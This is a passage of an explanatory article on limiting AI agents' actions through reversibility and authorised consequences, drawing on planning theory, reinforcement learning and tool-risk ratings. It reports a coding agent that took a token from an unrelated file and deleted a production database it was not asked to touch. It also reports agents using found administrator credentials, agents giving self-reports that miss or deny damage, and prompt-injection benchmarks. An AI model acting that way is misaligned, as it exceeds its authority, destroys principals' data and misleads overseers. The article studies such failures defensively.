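# Reversibility and divergence from human-authorised consequences as limits on what an AI agent changes

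## The two measures and why permission to act is not enough

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in an environment, usually by calling software tools. It can edit a file, run a database command, issue a refund or send a message. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose authority stands behind the work. An action's effects are the changes it causes in the environment, intended or not, and a side effect is one that the task did not call for. Deleting a file can have consequences far from that file, so counting effects requires an effect boundary, which is a declared part of the world within which somebody counts and checks them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use this idea to rate software tools in *Can You Undo It?*. They rate a call as having "no effect" if it changes no external state inside the declared boundary, but it may still change things elsewhere.

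Two measures can limit what an agent changes. Reversibility is whether somebody can undo an effect and restore the earlier state with the authority, information and time available. It has several competing formal definitions. Divergence is the difference between the actual effects and those the principal approved. It includes effects that nobody authorised and authorised effects that never happened.

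Most software runs a command if the caller holds a valid credential. It doesn't check whether the command can be undone or how far its consequences would diverge from what a human authorised. An incident in April 2026 shows what a credential check leaves out.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental firms, mostly car-rental operators, to manage reservations, payments and vehicle assignments. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using the coding agent built into Cursor, a code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account of what happened is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

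The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for tests, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of persistent storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, a string that a program presents to prove its rights. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it carried authority over Railway's whole programming interface. The agent used it to send a single command, volumeDelete, with the identifier of one volume, and Railway's interface required no confirmation. In nine seconds, the command deleted the production database, the live one that customers depended on, along with the volume's backups,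 which Railway kept in the same volume.

On the Saturday, Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup, and he wrote his post believing that everything newer might be lost. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, later reported Railway's statement that it had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. Railway keeps separate offsite "disaster backups", whether or not a customer has configured any. The agent's call had made the backups look unavailable in the user interface, which partly explains Crane's fear. For ABC News, Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both sides confirming the recovery, which took about 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact. No audit supports these statements, but the agreement between the two parties is some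 evidence, since Crane had already consulted lawyers and had little reason to flatter Railway. Railway has since changed its interface so that every deletion waits 48 hours before it becomes final, a delay that its web dashboard already had.

### What the token allowed and what anyone had approved

Abdelwahab explains that Railway's interface authenticated the request and ran it as it would have run one from an automated build script. The token had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway offers. Crane complains that every Railway token has this power. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. In both versions, the token permitted the call, but nobody had approved its consequence, the loss of the production database.

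Written rules did not prevent the loss. The agent's instructions banned destructive commands in Git, the version-control system, unless the user asked for them, and the agent later cited that ban against its own conduct. In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use PocketOS to distinguish defining a limit from enforcing it. They ask how a company could prove such a loss to an insurer. Their scoring gives a written prohibition little credit if the agent's tools and credentials still let it carry out the forbidden act.

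The agent had also misjudged the reach of its call. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, an article for IBM based on an interview with Crane, adds that the volume had the same name in both. The agent's explanation is weak evidence on its own, because a language model will give reasons when asked, whether or not they produced the action. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, estimate how often self-reports fail by running small open-weight models through thousands of database tasks with hidden hazards. When an agent did damage, it failed to give a usable report at least a fifth of the time, usually because it had used up its allotted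 turns. Of the reports that agents did write, at least 4% overlooked or denied the change. At PocketOS, though, the outcome supports the agent's explanation, since the task concerned staging and the call destroyed production.

A token limited to the staging environment would very likely have stopped the call at PocketOS, but Kaya and colleagues got mixed results when they tested restricted rights more generally. They gave agents the restricted rights that database vendors recommend, which mostly prevent dropping whole tables or emptying a store but, on nearly every system, still allow deleting individual records. On two systems, this eliminated the loss of original records. On four others, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, that loss barely changed, and between a third and a little over half of it came from deletions requested by an instruction the researchers had planted in the data. The agents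 had the right to make each of those deletions, but no principal wanted any of them. In 24 of 4,032 trials under restricted rights, agents also found an administrator's credential in a table and used it, mostly to make changes that their own account did not allow.

These counts come from small models on a synthetic shop database, and the researchers chose several of the analyses after seeing the first results, so the rates may not carry over to stronger agents. The underlying difficulty does carry over, because somebody grants permission in advance for a kind of command on a kind of object, but the consequence depends on what the command affects when it runs.

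The same gap can arise even when the user asked for the action. In an example from *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a traveller's $500 non-refundable certificate goes towards a $348 fare, and the remaining $152 is lost. The paper's system for tracking approvals treats that loss as a new consequence, which the user has to approve separately from the booking.

### Forty log files, two configuration files and an email

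A smaller case makes the two measures easier to distinguish. A principal authorises an agent to delete 40 log files on a staging server. The agent deletes them, but it also deletes 2 configuration files, which triggers 1 automatic email to customers. Suppose the server keeps no copy of the logs and nobody can recall the email, but a saved copy of the configuration files exists and the agent is permitted to restore them.

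| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | Empty in this run. The 40 log deletions would belong here if the server held deleted files for 48 hours | Deletion of 40 log files |
| **Not authorised** | Deletion of 2 configuration files | 1 email to customers |

A check based only on reversibility would flag the 40 log deletions, which the principal wanted, and allow the loss of the configuration files. A check based only on authorisation would allow the log deletions and flag the other three effects, but it would treat those three alike, even though a saved copy repairs two of them in moments and nothing repairs the third. It also would not warn a principal who approved the log deletions without realising they were permanent. Waghmare and Sufi state that their reversibility ratings do not replace authorisation or an assessment of severity, and they allow for a person to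 authorise an action from their most irreversible class. A system still needs a way to turn the two results into a decision to continue, pause or stop.

The count depends on where the effect boundary is drawn. If the boundary encloses only the server's file system, the run has 42 effects, 2 of them unauthorised, and an inspector will find no side effects once the configuration files are restored. If it also includes outgoing mail, the run has 43 effects, 3 of them unauthorised, and restoring the files still leaves the email, which nobody can recall. The same problem arises in Waghmare and Sufi's scheme. It classes deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message afterwards, but it rates a change that merely triggers a notification by the change alone. The deletion of the configuration files would therefore keep its mild rating despite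 the email. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification might rate the same call higher. *L3M* (2026), a software framework for running agents, has a separate category for cases where the framework can restore the agent's own state but the outside world may already have seen the effect.

PocketOS belongs in the bottom row of the table, but its column depends on who was trying to recover the data. Crane could not recover it with the tools Railway gave its customers, but Railway's staff could, from copies that neither he nor the agent could reach. An agent that judged reversibility from its own position would therefore have been right to call the deletion permanent. Kaya and colleagues see the same pattern in two earlier incidents, at the coding platform Replit in July 2025 and at DataTalks.Club in February 2026, where the agent's instructions did not stop it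 and a layer outside its reach saved the data.

### An early statement from planning theory

Both ideas are more than thirty years old. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planning program could carry out orders without doing harm along the way. In one of their scenarios, someone tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

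They proposed two kinds of condition. The stronger, *dont-disturb*, covers changes that the agent must never make. Write W₀ for the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ for the state after the agent's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that holds in W₀ also holds in every later Wⱼ. The agent has to avoid new violations but does not have to repair existing ones. In the disk scenario, C is the condition that each item is either on tape or still exists as a file. Before the planner adds an action, it tests the action's effects against each such condition. If there is a conflict, the planner must leave the action out unless it can prevent the harmful effect or make the condition hold anyway. In the disk scenario, it can do this by archiving the documents first. This is prior-state capture, which means saving a state before an action so that someone can restore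 it.

The weaker condition, *restore*, requires the agent to clean up after itself. If C holds in W₀, it must hold again in the final state, unless the goal requires otherwise. For example, an agent that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards. In Weld and Etzioni's scheme, a dont-disturb condition overrides a direct order, so the agent refuses a task that it can complete only by destroying the documents, but a restore condition gives way to the order. Their planner therefore first plans how to reach the goal, then plans the cleanup and drops any part of it that it cannot achieve. They admit that the planner may choose an action whose mess cannot be cleaned up, even though another action would have reached the goal without making one.

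They expected such cases to be uncommon in software, where "most actions are reversible" and designers often build in an inverse for each command. Railway's 48-hour delay is one such design. But their definitions and planning method assume that the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, that it is the only cause of change, and that its actions have fully predictable effects. The PocketOS agent did not meet the first assumption when it mistook a production volume for a staging one. Dont-disturb is also only a partial precursor to the comparison with authorised consequences, because it lists what the agent must not change. An effect nobody thought to list, such as the customer email, passes the test.

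The two conditions also differ in when they apply, which is why a reversible action can still do harm. Dont-disturb must hold after every action, while restore must hold only at the end. PocketOS had its database back by Sunday, so someone comparing the data before and after would see little wrong. But restoring the database did not undo the disruption on Saturday, when people arrived at rental counters in the morning to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them, and Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

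## Defining reversibility and learning it from experience

Weld and Etzioni's planner chose an action before checking whether it could undo that action. Later researchers in automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions from a description of what each one does, asked, before anyone has set a goal, whether an action can be undone. Their methods give exact answers but need a complete and correct description of the environment. A reinforcement learning agent, which improves by trial and error, can estimate reversibility from past runs without such a description.

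### Undoing an action in classical planning

A classical planning domain consists of variables, each with a set of possible values, and a list of actions. A state gives every variable a value. An action has preconditions, the values that must hold before it can run, and effects, the values it sets. It leaves all other variables unchanged. We write after(s, a) for the state that action a produces from state s. The action is reversible in s if some sequence π of listed actions leads back to s, so that after(after(s, a), π) = s.

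The answer depends on what is on the list, which is why the PocketOS deletion was irreversible for Crane but reversible for Railway's staff.

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general framework for reversibility. An action is universally reversible if it can be undone after running in any state that allows it. It is uniformly reversible over a set of states if one fixed sequence of actions, called a reverse plan, undoes it for all of them. *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) studies the strictest case, in which a single reverse plan works for every state where the action can run.

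Suppose an agent can set a server's timeout to any whole number of seconds up to 60, and it sets the timeout to 30. Whatever the earlier timeout was, the agent can undo the change by setting the old value again. But no single sequence of commands works for every earlier state, because the right command depends on the old value, which the server no longer holds. The change is therefore reversible under the non-uniform definition but not under the uniform one. The non-uniform definition assumes the old value is known, and in practice prior-state capture has to supply it.

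Many actions have a reverse plan that works only under some condition. Chrpa and colleagues use trucks to illustrate this. One-way roads lead from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. A truck that drives from A to B can return by driving to C and then to A, whatever else is true of the world. Without the road from C to A, it could never return, and the drive would be universally irreversible. Now add a rule that a truck may enter only a free location. Their algorithm looks for a reverse plan while keeping two lists, one of what must have held before the action and one of what holds now:

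1. Before the drive, the truck is at A and B is free. After it, the truck is at B and A is free.
2. To continue to C, the truck needs C to be free. Neither list settles this, so the algorithm adds "C is free" to the requirements on the starting state.
3. The truck drives from C to A. Everything on the list of requirements now holds again, so the algorithm stops.

The output is a reverse plan and the condition under which it works, which here is that C was free at the start. An action that is not always reversible is therefore not necessarily irreversible. Under the planning definition, an action is irreversible only if nothing can undo it from any of the states in question.

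Chrpa and colleagues also prove that if an action changes only variables that its preconditions mention, any single plan that undoes it from every state must also use only those variables. A plan that used another variable, such as whether C is occupied, would either require that variable to have a particular value or set it to one, so it would fail from states where the value was different. A program looking for such a plan can therefore ignore all other variables and search a much smaller space. If the smaller space contains no such plan, the full space doesn't either.

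Deciding whether other actions can undo a given one is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has any solution. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to actions with uncertain outcomes, for which an undo may be possible ("weak") or guaranteed ("strong"). *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, covers action templates such as "load package p onto truck t", each of which stands for one action per combination of objects.

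| Question | Proven cost |
|---|---|
| Can other actions undo this one from every state that meets a given condition? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does one fixed plan undo it from every state? | PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete if the plan's length is limited to a polynomial |
| With uncertain outcomes, is a return possible? | PSPACE-complete |
| With uncertain outcomes, is a return guaranteed? | EXPTIME-complete |
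| Can other actions undo every instance of a template, for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| The same for any set of objects, under an arbitrary logical condition? | Undecidable |

A PSPACE problem can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of its description, but all known methods for the hardest such problems can take exponential time. A program can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP problem. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. No program can solve every instance of an undecidable problem.

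These are worst cases, and many everyday actions are much easier to analyse. Unloading a package undoes loading it, whichever truck and package are involved, so a program has to establish this only once for the template. Med and colleagues cite earlier work in cloud management that used planning to confirm that administrators could undo an operation, or to tell them about permanent changes. The larger obstacle for a tool-using agent is getting a correct description, which the PocketOS agent did not have.

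### A graded measure of return

Reinforcement learning has states and actions too, but the next state after an action may be random. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. After each step the agent receives a number called a reward. It learns to maximise its total reward, with a discount factor γ making later rewards count for less.

These pieces give a measure of how hard it is to return. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

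R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that π takes to get from x to y and E is the expected value. To grade an action, take x as the state after it and y as the state before it. With γ = 0.9, a certain return in 2 steps gives 0.9² = 0.81, and one in 20 steps gives about 0.12. If the agent can never return, N is infinite and the value is 0. A program can compute the measure backwards from the target: R(y; y) is 1, and every other state's value is γ times the best average value that one action can reach.

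The single number combines how long a return takes with how likely it is. A route with a 50% chance of returning in 2 steps, and no chance of returning later, scores 0.405, while a guaranteed return in 9 steps scores only 0.387. An operator who cares about permanent loss would choose the guaranteed return. Setting γ to 1 removes the effect of delay, so the score becomes the highest achievable probability of ever returning, but then an undo that takes a year scores the same as one that takes a second.

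The discount also determines how many steps a return can take under a given threshold. If the minimum reachability is 0.5, the limit is 6 steps when γ = 0.9 and 68 when γ = 0.99. The measure also doesn't distinguish between amounts of irreversible damage, because breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both give 0. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability in their penalty for side effects.

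An agent that lacks a model of its environment cannot compute R, but it can learn an approximation by practising returning to its starting state. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a forward policy for the task together with a reset policy for returning the environment to where it started. The reset policy earns reward for getting back, so its value function, which predicts future reward, estimates how recoverable a state is. The agent does not take actions that would push this value below a threshold. If the reset policy fails to return the environment to its starting state, the agent asks a human to reset it.

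The method accepts a step if the agent can still return to its starting condition, even if it can't return to the state just before the step. Its estimate also depends on the reset policy's skill, whereas R assumes the best possible policy. Early in training, an unskilled reset policy makes recoverable states appear unrecoverable, so the agent rejects harmless actions. The opposite error is worse, because a value function that overestimates how recoverable an unseen state is lets the agent enter it.

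### Reading reversibility from the order of events

Training a separate reset policy takes practice time. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, used data that the agent produces anyway, the order in which states appear. If a broken vase always appears after an intact one, breaking it is probably irreversible. They define the precedence ψ(x, y) as the probability that y comes after x, given that both occur in the same run. For an action that leads from s to s′, the reversibility score is ψ(s′, s), the probability that the old state comes after the new one, averaged over the possible next states. A score near 0 means the step is irreversible, and 0.5 means that both orders are equally likely.

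In this example, a file can be in its folder (F), in the recycle bin (B) or erased (E), and we have records of three runs by an agent. We can estimate the scores for two states by pairing every visit to one with every visit to the other in the same run and counting how often each state comes first.

| Run | F–B pairs | F after B | B–E pairs | B after E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, B, F, B, E | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
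| F, B, F | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F, B, E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Emptying the bin correctly scores 0 out of 3. Moving the file to the bin scores 2 out of 7, or about 0.29, even though the restore command always works. An agent whose only run was F, B, F, B, F would have given this move a score of 0.5, and one that always emptied the bin would have given it 0. The software is the same in all three cases, so the score depends on the agent's habits as much as on the environment.

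When there are too many states to count, a neural network learns to predict the order from pairs of observations. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) criticise this version on several grounds. The network learns from one policy's runs, so its predictions can reflect that policy's quirks rather than the environment. It trains only on pairs within a fixed time window, so it misses any undo that takes longer. The same risk threshold then applies everywhere, even when some parts of the environment are far more forgiving than others. In the file example, a threshold of 0.3 would block moving a file to the bin based on the first agent's data but allow it based on the tidy agent's. (The paper prints the formula with the order reversed, but its interpretation of the values matches the definition above.)

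Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) used the same asymmetry earlier, in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, without comparing pairs. They assign every state s a number h(s), chosen so that h rises as much as possible, on average, from each moment to the next. A penalty keeps h from growing without limit. Moving back and forth between two states cannot raise h in both directions, so h should stay flat when movement is reversible and rise when agents take a step they never undo. The difference h(s′) − h(s) measures how irreversible the step from s to s′ is, and the agent can subtract any positive difference from its reward.

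With a simple penalty on the size of h, the exact solution gives each state a value proportional to the probability of being there at the end of a run minus the probability of being there at the start. If every run begins with an intact vase and ends with a broken one, the broken state gets the higher value. But if four states are connected in a row by one-way steps, and every long run begins in the first and ends in the last, the two middle states both get 0. The step between them then looks perfectly reversible, even though it is one-way. Penalising the size of each change in h instead spreads the rise evenly over all three steps and removes this error.

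Rahaman and colleagues tested neural-network versions of h on data from an agent that acted at random. In a 7 × 7 grid where vases disappeared when the agent walked into them, h jumped each time a vase broke and stayed level while the agent moved around. The jumps were of similar height, so h in effect counted the broken vases, which plain reachability cannot do. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when a box was pushed against a wall. But when the researchers added a clock to the state, h followed the clock, because its reading also never goes back. Records of real software are full of timestamps and growing logs, and an estimator that treats them as part of the state would have the same problem.

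They deliberately chose random actions, because data from a master of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery, would contain many vases going from broken to whole, and h would then rank broken vases as the earlier, safer state. A random agent is unlikely to repair pottery, but it is also unlikely to carry out any other skilled repair, and in complicated environments it never gets far enough to see many of the states that matter.

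### Asking a human which states are stuck

The methods based on order need no human labels, but Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, use some labels to get a more direct signal. Their method, PAINT, is for robots that practise without supervision and sometimes get stuck, for instance by pushing an object off the table. They call a state reversible if the agent can still get from it to the starting conditions, and irreversible if only outside help can get it back. This differs from asking whether a single action can be undone. In one of their mazes, an agent that falls into a trench can move around freely inside it, but every state in the trench counts as irreversible because the agent can't get out without help.

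The agent works on its own until a classifier, a neural network trained to distinguish reversible from irreversible states, gives less than a 0.5 probability that the current state is reversible. The agent then calls for a human, who resets the environment and labels the states visited since the last reset. If the agent could return to its starting point from one state, it could also have done so from every earlier state in the run, so each run consists of a reversible stretch followed by an irreversible one, which may be empty. The human checks the midpoint, which settles the labels for one half of the run, then repeats the process on the other half. A run of 25,000 steps needs about 15 checks. The new labels train the classifier, and the agent also learns to avoid irreversible states because reaching one earns a lower reward than any the task can give.

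Xie and colleagues tested PAINT only in simulation. In the maze, it needed an average of 3,260 labels to cover 200,000 visited states, while the competing safety methods needed a label for every state. In two object-handling tasks, it needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one for every 25,000 steps. They report up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods, which included *Leave No Trace* and the approach of Grinsztajn and colleagues. A running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

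The classifier was useful although it was inaccurate. In the maze, it correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible, but it marked everything else as stuck, including places from which the agent could easily return. Xie and colleagues see this as an advantage because the agent wastes less time on irrelevant areas, and for a fixed task they are right. It would work poorly if somebody gave the agent a new goal in one of those areas.

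Their theoretical guarantee does not cover such a case either. They prove that if the reversibility estimate is off by at most δ in every state, the learned policy has a value at most 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)² below that of the best policy, where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards and ε is the extra penalty for irreversible states. A wrong classification at the 0.5 cut-off means that δ is at least 0.5. The bound then exceeds (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), the whole range of total reward that the task can offer, so it guarantees nothing.

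PAINT also assumes that the best way to do the task never passes through an irreversible state. That suits a robot that repeatedly puts a mug on a shelf. But an agent ordered to delete 40 log files that have no copies must enter an irreversible state, and would have to call for a reset each time it succeeded. Labelling is also harder outside the laboratory, because the human has to know whether a state is reversible. On the Saturday of the PocketOS incident, Crane would probably have labelled his database as unrecoverable.

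### Rolling back steps during training

Sorstkins and colleagues added a way to undo steps to the estimate of reversibility. Their agent keeps a table of values Φ(s, a), one for each combination of state and action. After each step, it records the state it left and a deadline K steps ahead. If it returns to that state before the deadline, it records a 1, otherwise a 0, and Φ is the running average of these results. A low Φ reduces the reward for the action. Separately, if a step is at least three times as bad as the agent's current estimate, a rollback returns the agent to the previous state.

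They compared the method with standard Q-learning, which learns a table of expected rewards, in two small simulated worlds over 100,000 episodes each. In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. In Taxi, it carries a passenger and loses 10 points for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. All results are averages per episode.

| | Cliff: reward | Cliff: falls | Taxi: reward | Taxi: illegal actions |
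|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Reversibility estimate only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |

Sorstkins and colleagues report that their full method reduced falls and illegal actions by more than 99%. But rollback alone did slightly better, and the reversibility estimate alone did worse than no safety mechanism. They conclude that rollback is the decisive part.

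Even the rollback's success is smaller than it seems. In Taxi, the 110.2 illegal actions account for 1,102 of the 1,653 points that standard Q-learning lost. Without these penalties, the loss is about 551, almost exactly what the rollback-only agent lost, and that agent rolled back 110.3 times per episode. It seems to have attempted illegal actions about as often as before, while the simulator cancelled each one and its penalty. The cliff figures fit the same explanation, since subtracting 100 points for each of the 2.209 falls leaves a loss of about 179. The agents had also learned little about the task. The shortest safe route along the cliff is 13 moves, and both the standard agent and the full method averaged more than 180.

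The experiment is good evidence that an undo which always works, without penalty, removes the harm from mistakes, but it doesn't support the learned estimate. The best initial guess for Φ was also close to 0 in the cliff world and between 0.8 and 0.9 in Taxi, so the researchers had to tune the agent to how forgiving each world was, which it was supposed to learn for itself.

### Returns that never appear in the data

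All the learned methods have difficulty with an undo that exists but has never been used. If restoring a state takes one exact sequence of 10 actions, with 4 to choose from at each step, an agent acting at random has about a one in a million chance of performing it on each attempt. After 100,000 attempts it has most likely never returned, and its precedence score for the original action is 0, the same as for a truly irreversible one. The reachability measure, which assumes the best policy, gives 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Rahaman and colleagues' test with Mountain Car, a simulated car in a valley, shows a milder form of the effect. With friction, h was highest where the car stood still at the bottom, because cars driven at random end up there, although a skilled driver can get out, which is the goal of the task.

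This mistake makes an agent too cautious. The opposite mistake, treating an irreversible step as safe, is more dangerous. *Learning the Arrow of Time* warns of it too, because two states with no route between them can still have the same h, so a difference of zero does not prove there is a way back. PAINT has a similar problem with irreversible states that first turn up late in training. The classifier may label them reversible, and the agent then calls for help much later than it should.

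More training data would reduce both errors, but the data on irreversible steps come from agents that took them. Xie and colleagues say that their agent will inevitably enter some irreversible states while it explores. In the maze, they had it act at random for a while once it predicted that it was stuck, and it learned markedly faster because it saw more irreversible states and a wider variety of them. Sorstkins and colleagues' agent also has to step off the cliff before the rollback can return it to an earlier state. These mistakes do little harm in a simulator, or when a person is standing by to pick up the mug. An agent with access to a production database can learn from experience that deleting the only copy of something is permanent, but only by deleting one. If somebody declares a reversibility class for the tool in advance, the agent doesn't need that trial.

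## Rating the reversibility of software tool calls

A language-model agent usually works with a list of tools that its developer chose in advance. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of arguments, which are the values the agent fills in when it calls the tool. Before the agent runs, a person can read the list and record which calls can be undone. This avoids the damaging trial runs that the learned methods need.

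A written rating also lets other people inspect its assumptions. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) build on the learned measures but have a person write down how each tool can be undone. They add that the assumptions can still be wrong. A rating also has to cover situations the rater has not seen, whereas the planning definitions gave an answer for each state.

### Five levels of recovery

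Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, Reversibility Classes, has five levels. A level describes what happens if the call succeeds as requested, so it does not cover tool malfunctions. The level also depends on the principal, because recovery counts only if the principal's existing rights and interfaces allow it.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | No external state changes inside the effect boundary | Act |
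| R1, restorable | The principal can write back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another human, an outside process or unbounded effort. Changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state also belong here | Ask every time |
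| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without a human |

R1 has three requirements. First, there must be a full record of the earlier state, in a version history that the principal can reach or in a copy made before the call. Second, the principal must already be able to restore that state without anyone's help. Third, no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first requirement and fail the other two. Only Railway's staff could restore the database after the PocketOS deletion, so the deletion failed the second requirement and counts as R3.

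One tool can do both harmless and harmful things, so the rater gives it a base class for its broadest effect and then adds rules that change the class depending on the arguments. The software tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the base class applies. Suppose a database tool accepts any command and has a base class of R4. Waghmare and Sufi warn against lowering the class for every command that starts with SELECT, the word that begins a query, because such a command can call a function that changes data. They want each lowering rule to match only a narrow form of command that is known to be safe, rather than any command that lacks obviously dangerous words.

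When a call has several effects, the call gets the class of the worst one. A tool without a record gets R4, unless it comes with trusted hints that the software can translate. A company can lower a class if it records a reason, but it cannot lower the class of a disclosure. One accepted reason is prior-state capture, where the company declares what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The call counts as R1 only once the company's system confirms that the copy exists. The classifier never makes the copy or checks that it is complete.

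The classification doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same settings always gets the same class. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of their rules, and all gave the expected class. But they derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the result shows that the code follows the rules, not that the rules are right.

### The hints that tools already carry

Many tools already come with a simpler rating. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which an agent's software, called the client, finds and calls tools that a server offers. On the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) presents four yes-or-no hints as "a basic risk vocabulary":

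- whether the tool changes anything
- whether its changes are destructive or only add something
- whether the client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments
- whether the tool deals with an open world of outside parties

Under the Model Context Protocol, if a tool can make changes and its provider leaves the second hint blank, the client should assume that the changes are destructive.

None of the four hints shows whether a call can be undone. The destructive hint is the closest to a measure of reversibility, but overwriting a file counts as destructive even when a saved copy can restore it. Posting a public message doesn't count as destructive, because it only adds something, yet it can't be fully undone once people have read it. The repeat hint is a worse guide to reversibility. A permanent deletion can count as safe to repeat, because deleting a file twice has the same result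 as deleting it once.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes to compare them with their own ratings. A read-only tool becomes R0, and any other tool that reaches the open world becomes R4. Among the remaining tools, those that only add things become R1 and destructive ones R3. Nothing becomes R2, because no hint covers compensation. Their registry rates 536 tools from 20 servers, and they found comparable hints for 481 of them. The translated hints differed from the registry's ratings for 118 of these, about a quarter. The hints gave a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33.

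Most of the agreement on the other three quarters comes from tools that only read. The registry rates 303 of the 481 tools R0, and the ratings from the hints match for 280 of these. They match for only 83 of the other 178. If a system asks a human before using any tool rated R2 or higher, the choice of rating changes what happens for 61 tools. With the hints, the system would ask about 41 tools that the registry rates below R2, and would not ask about 20 that the registry rates R2 or higher. Ten of those 20 have a read-only hint, although the registry rates them irreversible.

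These figures count disagreements, and Waghmare and Sufi do not treat their registry, which they drafted with AI assistance, as the truth. But the hints can also be wrong, because they come from whoever offers the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, warns that hints may not describe a tool accurately and that clients should never base decisions on hints from an untrusted server. A malicious server could mark a deletion as read-only, and the translation would rate it R0. Waghmare and Sufi therefore use only trusted hints, and only where the registry has no record.

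### How well the ratings survived a review

Of the registry's 536 tools, 333 are R0, 31 are R1, 18 are R2, 39 are R3 and 115 are R4. To check these draft ratings, Waghmare and Sufi selected 150 tools. Sufi rated 148 of them and left two unrated for lack of evidence about how they worked. Of Sufi's ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

The review is weak evidence for or against the ratings' accuracy. Sufi, a co-author, approved 139 of an AI system's suggested ratings in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong. The AI rated a browser search tool R0 and missed its option to name an output file. Waghmare and Sufi state that the review does not measure independent agreement, and they left the approved ratings uncorrected.

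The match rate of 51% also depends on how the sample was chosen. It included every R1 and R2 tool, and these are rare in the registry and hard to rate.

| Registry class | Tools rated in the review | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

Weighting each row by its share of the registry would raise the match rate to about 74%. The R1 row is the most worrying, because R1 is the only class of tools that change something and that an agent can run without asking. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools to a higher class. Many disagreements in the review were about whether an outsider might see the change, who would carry out the recovery and whether to count a possible failure. A rater who answers these questions cautiously will leave R1 almost empty, so an agent would have to ask before nearly every change, but generous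 answers will let it make changes that nobody can fully undo. Waghmare and Sufi found one such case in their recovery tests, an R1 tool whose documented undo fails in some circumstances.

### Replaying recorded runs

A rating affects an agent's actions only when a gate uses it. A gate is a check outside the agent that allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a human for approval, and an approval point is a moment when the gate sends an action to a human. Waghmare and Sufi tested their gate on recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on two public benchmarks. In AgentDojo, some of the data the agent reads contains planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. In τ²-bench, the agent serves simulated customers. Of the recorded runs, 949 had planted instructions and 1,209 were benign.

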